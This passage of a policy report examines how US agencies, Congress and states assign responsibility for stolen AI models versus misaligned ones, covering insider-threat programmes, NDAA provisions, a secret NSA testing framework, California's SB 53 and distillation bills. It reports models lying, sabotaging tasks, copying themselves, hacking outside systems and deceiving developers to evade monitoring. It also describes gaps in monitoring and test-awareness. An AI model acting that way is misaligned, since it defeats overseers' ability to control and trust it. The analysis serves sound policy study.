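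Developers could still face consequences outside criminal law. Johnson's interviewees mentioned civil suits, state regulators and the Federal Trade Commission, which might treat unauthorised hacking by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice. The FBI can investigate a foreign intelligence service's break-in at a company under statutes it has used for decades. But if a company's own AI agent breaks into another company, the most promising legal responses come from consumer protection officials and private lawyers rather than security institutions.

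### How agencies decide whom to trust

Agencies that hold secrets rely on prosecution only as a last resort. They first try to keep untrustworthy people away from the secrets, mainly through security clearances.

An applicant for a clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers against official records and interview people who know the applicant. Adjudicators then weigh the results under 13 guidelines that apply across the federal government, including ones on allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, money troubles, drinking and past handling of protected information. Most failings do not disqualify an applicant automatically, because adjudicators are supposed to judge the whole person. Someone who receives a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement and still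 sees only what the job requires.

Vetting continues for as long as a person keeps the clearance. The government used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, it is replacing those reviews with continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert officials to changes. An arrest or a sudden large debt can then prompt a review within days.

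Insider-threat programmes also monitor how people use their access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects the official definitions. In 2012 the National Insider Threat Task Force, which sets standards for federal agencies, defined the threat as damage to national security by an insider who uses "her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly". The definition from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) likewise covers harm that people do "intentionally or unintentionally", including through carelessness or mistakes.

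These definitions fit misalignment much more easily than the rules of counterintelligence do, because they require neither a foreign power nor a hostile motive. One of the memo's examples is Terry Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network, who had legitimate control of the system and denied it to others. His case involved no foreign spy, but he fits the category as well as Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to an adversary.

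The word "insider" is the obstacle, because most of the rules, though not all, use it to refer to a human being. A 2016 act of Congress and a 2014 Defense Department text use the phrase "a person", and a 2021 Defense Department text defines insiders as "personnel". Even the task force's broad wording includes "her/his", which implies a human. An official who read these rules literally would log a clerk's accidental leak as an insider incident but would have no clear instruction to do so if a model leaked the same information.

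### The proposal to treat models as insiders

In their June 2026 memo, Pistillo and colleagues propose closing this gap. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive and other misaligned behaviour, and the fourth works at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. They reduce the official definitions to two conditions: an insider has authorised access to something valuable, and takes actions that can damage national security, whether on purpose or not.

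The authors think models in government already meet the first condition. The Pentagon has put models on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its labels for classified environments. Its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, has reached more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build there may handle the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

For the second condition, the memo relies mostly on laboratory tests in which models have lied, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. It matches each behaviour to an existing term. A model that secretly passed classified material to a journalist would have committed a "leak", and one that deleted code to stop a system running would fit CISA's definition of virtual sabotage. The memo acknowledges that such behaviour in a contrived test does not prove a model will do the same at work. But insider programmes already cover honest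 mistakes, which models undoubtedly make.

The memo recommends that the government, at a minimum, test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously and block misaligned actions promptly, and keep strengthening controls that would limit the damage if testing and monitoring failed. It also recommends written rules on which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and procedures for containing a model, withdrawing its permissions and holding a formal review. A model would have to keep demonstrating its reliability, as a cleared employee does under continuous vetting, instead of passing one check when the government buys it.

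This is a clever way to make misalignment legible. It requires no new theory of machine intent and no new agency. It gives a programme that already has forms, staff and training courses responsibility for a risk that officials find strange. But the authors go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

The comparison works best for access. A system administrator grants a model its credentials, can record what it opens, and can revoke its access. Models may even be easier to monitor than people. Agencies already monitor user activity on classified networks, but they cannot follow an employee home, whereas a well-designed system can force everything a model does through recorded channels. An agency can also give a model thousands of trial runs at a job before granting it access, which no human applicant would tolerate. The trial runs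 are informative only if the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test as when it doesn't.

Personal history is a much weaker point of comparison. A clearance investigation works because a person's past stays relevant. A model has no debts, drinking habits or relatives abroad for a foreign service to exploit. An adjudicator could find rough equivalents for some of the clearance guidelines, such as treating tampered training data as a kind of foreign influence. But the developer owns the records that would reveal the tampering, and a government investigator may have no right to see them. A model's record also becomes much less useful when the developer releases a new version.

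Punishment hardly carries over to models, since nobody has shown that threats deter a model the way prison or a lost career may deter a cleared employee. Insider programmes also try to intervene before someone does damage, for instance by noticing a grievance and offering help. Retraining is a possible counterpart for models, but the agency using a model usually could not do it alone.

A clearance belongs to one named person, and when that person turns out to be a spy, most colleagues are still trustworthy. A model may run as thousands of copies with different instructions and tools but the same weights. If one copy leaks a document because of something it learned in training, every other copy is under suspicion. Suspending one analyst disrupts an agency very little, but suspending a model that hundreds of thousands of staff depend on could halt much of its work. The official deciding would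 therefore be under heavy pressure to find that the incident was a one-off. A clearance programme for models would need to settle in advance whether a disqualifying act counts against one copy, one configuration or the model as a whole.

These objections don't defeat the proposal, because human vetting is also unreliable. Hanssen and Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who had access to the identities of covert American agents, both held positions with access to highly classified information. Agencies keep insider programmes because they expect vetting to miss some people. Vetting is weaker still for models, so an agency would have to depend even more on restricting their access and monitoring what they do.

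The legal change would also be small. A department could redefine "personnel" in its insider policy to include AI models, although Congress would have to amend any statutory definition. Fitting a model into the CFAA is much harder, because liability under that law depends on what somebody knew. The legibility gap is therefore wide in criminal law and fairly narrow in access rules, where agencies already deal with unintended harm.

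### Models at work inside their developers

Federal insider programmes protect the government's own information and systems. They apply to agencies and to contractors with cleared staff, and the June memo stays within that scope. An AI company would be covered for any classified work it does, but its research agents, which write its code and run its experiments, would not be covered because they mostly handle no government secrets.

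Yet the incidents of 2026 involved all the leading companies and began with models in use inside them, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a later report from Apollo Research. They describe misaligned agents inside a company as holding a privileged "insider" position, from which the agents could influence how the company trains and tests its next model. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development that month, up from under 1 per cent in February.

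People see very little of this activity directly. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and staff read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged material first, and no insider programme has people reading every employee's messages, so the ratio is less worrying than it sounds. But if the monitors are the same kind of model as the agents, a developer has to consider whether they share the agents' faults. An agency that uses software to sort its alerts does not usually have to consider whether the software shares the suspect's faults.

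Companies could extend their insider programmes to cover agents. RAND's levels for protecting research secrets already call for these programmes, but to catch people who leak or steal. Many of the same logs and access limits would work for agents. But developers disclose information about their internal agents voluntarily, and each uses its own measures, so officials cannot compare companies. The Apollo report proposes a minimum standard of disclosure. This would let the government see more of what happens inside developers, but it would not let the government withdraw an agent's access, as it can with a cleared employee.

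### A security label for an American company

In 2026 the Pentagon labeled an American AI developer a "supply chain risk", though misalignment was not the reason. Procurement law allows the Pentagon to exclude suppliers in this security category. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code defines the risk as one that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, or maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it. The obvious target is a foreign supplier whose equipment might contain a hidden back door.

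In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was applying the label to Anthropic, whose models the military was already using. In a dispute over contract terms, Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation that the department had made under a different procurement statute, so that one remained in force while the litigation continued. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Axios report of 19 April that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the blacklist.

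The statute's phrase about an unwanted function would describe a misaligned model fairly well, except that an adversary must have put the function there. As written, the category therefore has the same gap as the rest of security law. But Anthropic, a domestic company in an open disagreement with its customer, was also a poor fit, and the Pentagon applied the label anyway. That decision counts against the strong claim that legibility alone determines what security institutions do. Officials had their own reasons to act, although the poor fit did give Anthropic grounds to challenge them in court.

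## Which offices hold the mandate and the money

The FBI investigated Linwei Ding under its existing mandate, using agents who knew this kind of case. No federal agency has the same role for misaligned models, but several American offices have part of what they would need to take responsibility for misalignment, such as a mandate or a budget. The offices responsible for theft are in a much stronger position, although none of them can make an ordinary commercial developer protect its model.

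### Who deals with a stolen model

The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States and investigates economic espionage. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) coordinates other agencies and warns companies about foreign spies, but the law bars it from running investigations. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and helps defend classified networks, has an AI Security Center. Congress wrote the centre into law in the defence act for fiscal 2025, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security.

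The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations and inspects contractors that hold classified information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which technologies need an export licence. In January 2025 the bureau issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The requirement would have constrained companies that send weights abroad openly, but thieves would have ignored it.

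These offices are better at responding to a theft than at preventing one. DCSA can inspect how a company handles classified work, but most leading models are commercial products that fall outside its rules. NCSC and the NSA can advise developers, but developers don't have to follow the advice. The FBI needs something to investigate, and a company that hasn't noticed a theft won't report it. If a foreign service stole a model, Congress would expect the FBI to find the culprit, but no agency would have to explain why the company's defences were poor.

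### Who may work on misalignment

CAISI is the nearest thing to a federal office for testing models. It began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It exists through administrative decisions like that one, and it tests American models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

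CAISI is free to study misalignment but not required to. In March 2026 CNAS recommended adding alignment to the centre's focus areas, including a model's capacity for strategic deception and hidden communication. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that a June directive then restricted CAISI, which it describes as the government's main AI testing unit, responsible for evaluating models before release and telling the public what they can do. The article links the directive to growing concern about people misusing models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so even this dispute over CAISI's role was mostly about human attackers.

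Research agencies can fund work on misalignment. CNAS names the National Science Foundation, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and DARPA's intelligence counterpart, IARPA. It expects companies to underinvest in alignment because they are competing for market share. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan also recommended investment in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness (ETO AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). But a plan is weaker than a statutory duty, and funding research on deceptive models doesn't make an agency responsible for those in use.

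The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a civil regulator, can use its powers over unfair or deceptive practices to investigate what a company promised about its model and whether the model harmed consumers. It has no general duty to test models for misalignment before they cause harm.

The table lists the main offices. Budget and staff figures are rounded, come from recent years, and cover whole agencies unless otherwise noted.

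| Office | Mandate relevant here | Legal basis | Budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigates espionage and theft of trade secrets | Executive Order 12333 and criminal statutes | More than $10 billion and 30,000 staff |
| NCSC | Coordinates counterintelligence, warns companies | Counterintelligence Enhancement Act of 2002 | Secret |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Advises on protecting AI from states | Defence acts for fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Secret |
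| DCSA | Vets people, inspects cleared contractors | Executive orders on clearances and industrial security | Largely fees for background checks; thousands of staff |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Licenses sensitive exports | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Around $200 million; several hundred staff |
| CAISI | Tests models by agreement | Commerce Department decision | Around $10 million; small staff |
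| DARPA | May fund alignment research | Defence research law | More than $4 billion; about 220 staff |
| Pentagon's model assessment team | Sets standards for the Pentagon's own models | Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act | No money named in the section; members from existing offices |
| FTC | Acts on unfair or deceptive practices | FTC Act | Around $400 million; more than 1,000 staff |

Adding up the rows for each risk would give a meaningless comparison. The FBI's $10 billion also pays for work on terrorism, gangs and fraud, and only a small, unpublished part goes on protecting AI companies. The government publishes a total for its intelligence programmes but keeps the shares of the NSA and NCSC secret. The Pentagon requested $15.1 billion for cyberspace activities in fiscal 2026, 4.1 per cent more than the year before, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and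 electronics. That request, too, covers far more than AI, and some of what it buys, such as better network monitoring, would also help against a misaligned model.

The offices that deal with theft are more permanent than CAISI. All of them except the NSA's AI centre existed before anyone worried about model weights, and their leaders can quickly move trained investigators to an AI case without asking Congress for a new programme. CAISI would have to find the people first, and a Commerce Secretary who lost interest could change its priorities or close it.

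### What Congress ordered in the 2026 defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, covers both protecting AI from attackers and assessing the AI the government uses, so it shows how precisely Congress can describe each problem.

Section 6601, the main provision on theft, requires the NSA's director to develop guidance for defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation states, to identify vulnerabilities and to work with outside bodies, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The guidance advises developers rather than ordering them to act, but the section specifies the danger, the likely attacker and the responsible official.

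Two other sections concern the Pentagon's own systems. Section 1512 requires a cybersecurity policy on AI within 180 days and a full report on threats and defences by 31 August 2026, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 1513 requires a security framework for the department's AI that takes cost into account, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Companies that sell to the Pentagon may therefore have to meet security standards that the rest of the industry does not.

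The act's provisions on assessment are just as mandatory, but they are slower and less specific. The fullest is section 1533, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). It creates a team under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write a common framework for assessing models. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The department had to set up the team by 1 June 2026. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework, and the department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Developers replace their models every few months, so many of the models in use when the act passed will have been replaced by then.

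Section 1533 doesn't mention misalignment, though the team could cover it under testing or under a clause that lets it add any elements it thinks appropriate. The team would still miss the models that most worry alignment researchers. A "major" system must have at least 500 users in the department a year and support its operations or administration, and the definition excludes systems used solely for research or testing and not yet deployed. An agent that writes code inside a developer's laboratory is outside the section altogether because it isn't a Pentagon system.

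Section 1535 comes closest to addressing loss of control. It sets up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to prepare for systems more advanced than any that exist. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the text, which explicitly includes artificial general intelligence. Lawfare notes that the statute does not define that term and that it commonly refers to AI that can automate most jobs requiring human thinking.

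The committee must develop guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical", and assess whether people could override an AI system through technical, policy or other controls. It must also study how American adversaries might use advanced AI and how to counter them. A committee of this rank could get the services to take human control seriously. Apollo Research (2025) thought the section could be highly consequential for AI security. But these very senior people need to meet only once every three months, and the section expires at the end of 2027. Their report, due by 31 January 2027 with an unclassified version for the public, will show how much time they spent on the override question.

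ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* sets out a separate duty for the intelligence agencies. Their chief AI officer, or another officer whom the Director of National Intelligence designates, must set testing standards in proportion to risk, including benchmarks for safety and trustworthiness. The section also requires standards for a secure computing environment in which agencies can test models before buying them. It applies only to the intelligence community and sets no deadline for the standards. The common uses it mentions are machine translation and object detection and recognition. A model that translates well could pass tests designed around those uses even if it sometimes deceived its operators.

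CNAS proposed using all three assessment sections to bring alignment into official testing. It wants agencies to run exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators, with the same access to email or code repositories that a real model would have. These exercises test whether the agency's controls would catch the red team, and they work even if nobody can determine the model's goals. Section 1534 could provide a place to hold them because it sets up a task force on isolated computing environments for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. CNAS also suggests holding them at the defence AI institutes covered by section 224. That section authorises the Defense Secretary to establish the institutes, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National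 Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")* (2025), which leaves the decision to the Secretary.

Congress assigned the government work that could reveal misalignment, with duties, deadlines and reports to committees, but only as a buyer and user of AI. Only the provision on theft extends beyond the government's own systems to privately held technology at risk.

### The June order gave the NSA the deciding role

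President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, did more to settle who tests the most advanced models. It gives the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cyber agency, CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

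Developers can choose whether to take part. Those that do can ask the government whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They also help choose the partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access to strengthen their defences. A rejected May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order says that nothing in its section on testing authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

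The order's stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Its terms for giving officials access to a model cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, because the government itself could become the source of a leak. The order doesn't mention misalignment, loss of control or a model acting without instructions. Its criminal provision directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which also requires a human culprit.

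The order also requires officials to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, and to expand recruitment of cybersecurity specialists. It specifies no new funding and does not require anyone to recruit alignment researchers.

Testing for cyber capability is still useful against misalignment. A model needs hacking skill to break out of a well-defended network, so a high score is a warning of what the model could do if it tried. But the NSA's test, as the order describes it, would not show whether the model was likely to try. The 30-day window also depends on a planned release, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before the window opened.

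The choice of the NSA as judge helps explain why the offices responsible for misalignment are weak. The White House already had CAISI, a civilian testing office with new agreements from three large developers. It gave the decision to an intelligence agency instead, and made the Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of several parties to consult. BGR reports that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations. Officials who wanted to measure cyber capability had good reason to choose the NSA, which has the expertise and can handle secrets. But an agency with that background will probably look first at what a hostile user could do with a model.

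The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE's, which have no financial stake in the result. Agencies would still make the final decision. This would take time and money, but the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. A second assessor might also notice behaviour that a cyber benchmark doesn't measure, if its contract allowed it to look for such behaviour.

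### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline. It would not describe the contents or say who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over it with companies in staff-level meetings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, which left other companies, researchers and allied governments guessing how the policy would work.

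Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and obtained 132 pages, but officials had blacked out almost everything of substance. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

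Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published cyber benchmark could help a foreign intelligence service or a developer prepare for the test. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the list of dangers they test for. The AI Now Institute wrote in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the leaked details left out many core safety concerns. Leaks are weak evidence, and the agencies may have added tests for misalignment that the order didn't require, but outsiders can't hold them to those tests.

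### The September accord makes companies their own overseers

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the scheme also includes internal monitoring. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

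Basu writes that the accord was Washington's response to a run of safety failures, including models that had hacked outside systems. It therefore relates more directly to misalignment than the June order, which began from concerns about cyber capability and foreign adversaries. Monitoring and outside evaluation could catch a model that disobeyed its developers, and would also help prevent theft.

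The accord leaves responsibility with the companies. A company's board has money, staff and authority over its models, so in those respects it is better placed than CAISI to take on that responsibility. But the board is also responsible for the company's profits, and when a safety check delays a product, it has to choose between the check and the profits. Basu mentions no government office that would receive the audits and no penalty for a company that skipped them. The FTC might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but somebody would first have to discover the breach.

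The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text allows for future laws or regulations. Members of Congress had proposed several, but none had passed by early December.

### State laws give misalignment an office and a form

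Three states have gone further than the federal government, and California's law is the clearest evidence against the claim that no one is responsible for misalignment. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines to include a model evading the control of its developer or user. The framework must also cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and manages risks from models it uses internally, including models that circumvent its oversight.

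Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this causes death or injury.
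- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last item is a legal category for misalignment, and it doesn't require a foreign power, a human culprit or an injury. A theft of weights becomes a reportable incident only once somebody gets hurt, so on this one form California has made deception by a model easier to record than espionage.

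The thresholds exclude many incidents. If an American developer's agent mined cryptocurrency as ROME did, the company would probably have nothing to report, because nobody was hurt and there may have been no deception. An agent that hacked another company might also fall outside the list unless it had deceived its own developer in a dangerous enough way. The developer writes its own framework and is the first to judge whether an incident meets the definition. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies concerned.

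New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day. It will be the first to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could challenge a company's account of its own controls but could not yet certify the model's objective.

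These laws cover the leading developers, and a fault in a model built in California can also affect customers in Virginia. But only California's law is in force, and the states' authority is insecure. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported in June that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The three safety laws may survive, but developers may hesitate to build their compliance around rules that Congress could suspend.

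Several offices therefore have some responsibility for misalignment, but their powers are limited. California can require a report and fine a company that hides an incident. The NSA can measure the hacking ability of models that developers volunteer for testing, CAISI can test what a developer agrees to show it, and the Pentagon can refuse to use a model. If a developer reported that its model had deceived employees, California's Office of Emergency Services would receive the report. No federal office would have to find out why the model did it, and none of the laws and orders described here gives an official a clear power to make the company stop using the model internally in the meantime.

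Several offices already have limited responsibility for misalignment, so Congress would not have to create a new agency. It could require CAISI to test for deception, extend section 1533 to models that developers use internally, or let federal investigators see California's reports. Each change would be modest by the standards of security legislation, so the lack of an obvious office is a poor reason to make none of them.

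## Congressional action on China and on misaligned AI

Extending the powers of these offices would take votes in Congress. In 2026, Republicans and Democrats sponsored bills together on both China and AI regulation. But the complaint about Chinese copying went from a company's letter to a unanimous committee vote in under ten weeks, and no bill on misaligned models moved nearly as fast. This record only partly supports the common view that China unites the two parties more easily than AI regulation does.

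### From a company's letter to a committee vote

In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee investigates, holds hearings and recommends bills to other committees, but it can't write legislation itself. Its staff work on China full time. Congress has no comparable committee on misaligned AI.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the select committee about the stakes of American leadership in AI. Mahmood, who wants the government to go on the offensive against Chinese theft, cited the letter in written testimony for a hearing on 16 April. He reported that all the major American AI companies, including Google, Anthropic and xAI, had accused Chinese firms of distilling their models. The day before the hearing, Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, introduced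 H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). A week earlier, the House Select Committee on China had laid the groundwork for other bills in the same package with *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a report on China's chip and AI industries that recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, according to the select committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The White House issued its memorandum on distillation the day after the vote. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

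Nobody in this sequence had to invent anything. The companies could name the firms, and the committee already dealt with export controls and sanctions.

### What the model theft bill would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker might bypass access controls, use false credentials or break terms of service that forbid training other models this way. What companies had treated as a breach of contract would therefore become a national security matter. Officials could infer an attacker's purpose from the number and timing of queries, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule, without needing a written admission from a Chinese firm.

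As introduced, the bill gives the State Department 180 days to identify the foreign entities that have carried out attacks and those that have supplied fraudulent accounts. The department would publish the attackers' names. A group of agencies would also have to vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. The vote is required only for attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns of early 2026 would not trigger it. The president could freeze the American property of any attacker the assessment identifies, but would not have to.

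Just Security defends this discretion because a president who can postpone sanctions can use them to bargain. It also concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any particular Chinese laboratory depends on distillation, which alone would make the assessment useful.

The bill's progress slowed after April. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have attached the bill's text to a larger bill, and Just Security had suggested the annual defence bill as a possible route. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the defence bill had passed the House but had only cleared committee in the Senate. A month later, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

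### Agreement about China, disagreement about the remedy

In July the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions the day before, but by October the administration had not sanctioned any Chinese laboratory for distillation. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had been on the Entity List since January 2025, but that listing restricts exports to the company without freezing its assets. In October the State Department did sanction the five Chinese entities in Linwei Ding's network, so the government was willing to punish smaller targets over trade secrets.

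One difficulty is that many Americans use Chinese models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure. The other, which includes many software engineers who rely on these models, warns about the cost and denies that anyone has stolen anything. Fedasiuk would punish the fraud but not distillation itself, a technique every AI laboratory uses. He also thinks many in Washington exaggerate how much distillation explains. DeepSeek's efficiency breakthrough of January 2025 came mainly from a change in its reinforcement learning, and he expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

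The sharpest disagreement over chips was between Congress and the president. In January 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain AI chip exports to China, although Trump had said he would allow Nvidia to sell there (Roll Call, 2026). The same day it voted 47 to 0 to commission a report on China's AI capabilities.

In the April votes, members similarly agreed more readily on assessments, penalties and enforcement than on bills that would shift power between departments or cost American companies sales. The committee approved all 22 measures before it, ten of them without a vote against. But a bill to let the State, Defense and Energy secretaries propose export rules passed by only 25 to 19, and one restricting sales of chipmaking equipment passed by 36 to 8.

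The next distillation bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, was more modest. Announced in October by Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, it would have NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. Johnson also notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from writers, artists and media organisations who allege that the companies trained models on their work without permission.

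On 20 November Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. No Democrat joined the two chairmen in releasing it. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) dates the investigation to April. Investigators requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

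The chairmen found that Chinese models were already in wide use because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. In their foreword, they compare this to the history of Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The comparison gives legislators a ready-made remedy, but the chairmen admit that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because anyone can download, adapt and rename it.

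The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that the behaviour of Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is close to the concerns of alignment researchers. The chairmen may have had deliberate tampering in mind, but many of the tools for detecting it would also detect misalignment. Two committees with no special interest in alignment took up the problem because the developer was foreign.

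### Bills aimed at developers' own systems

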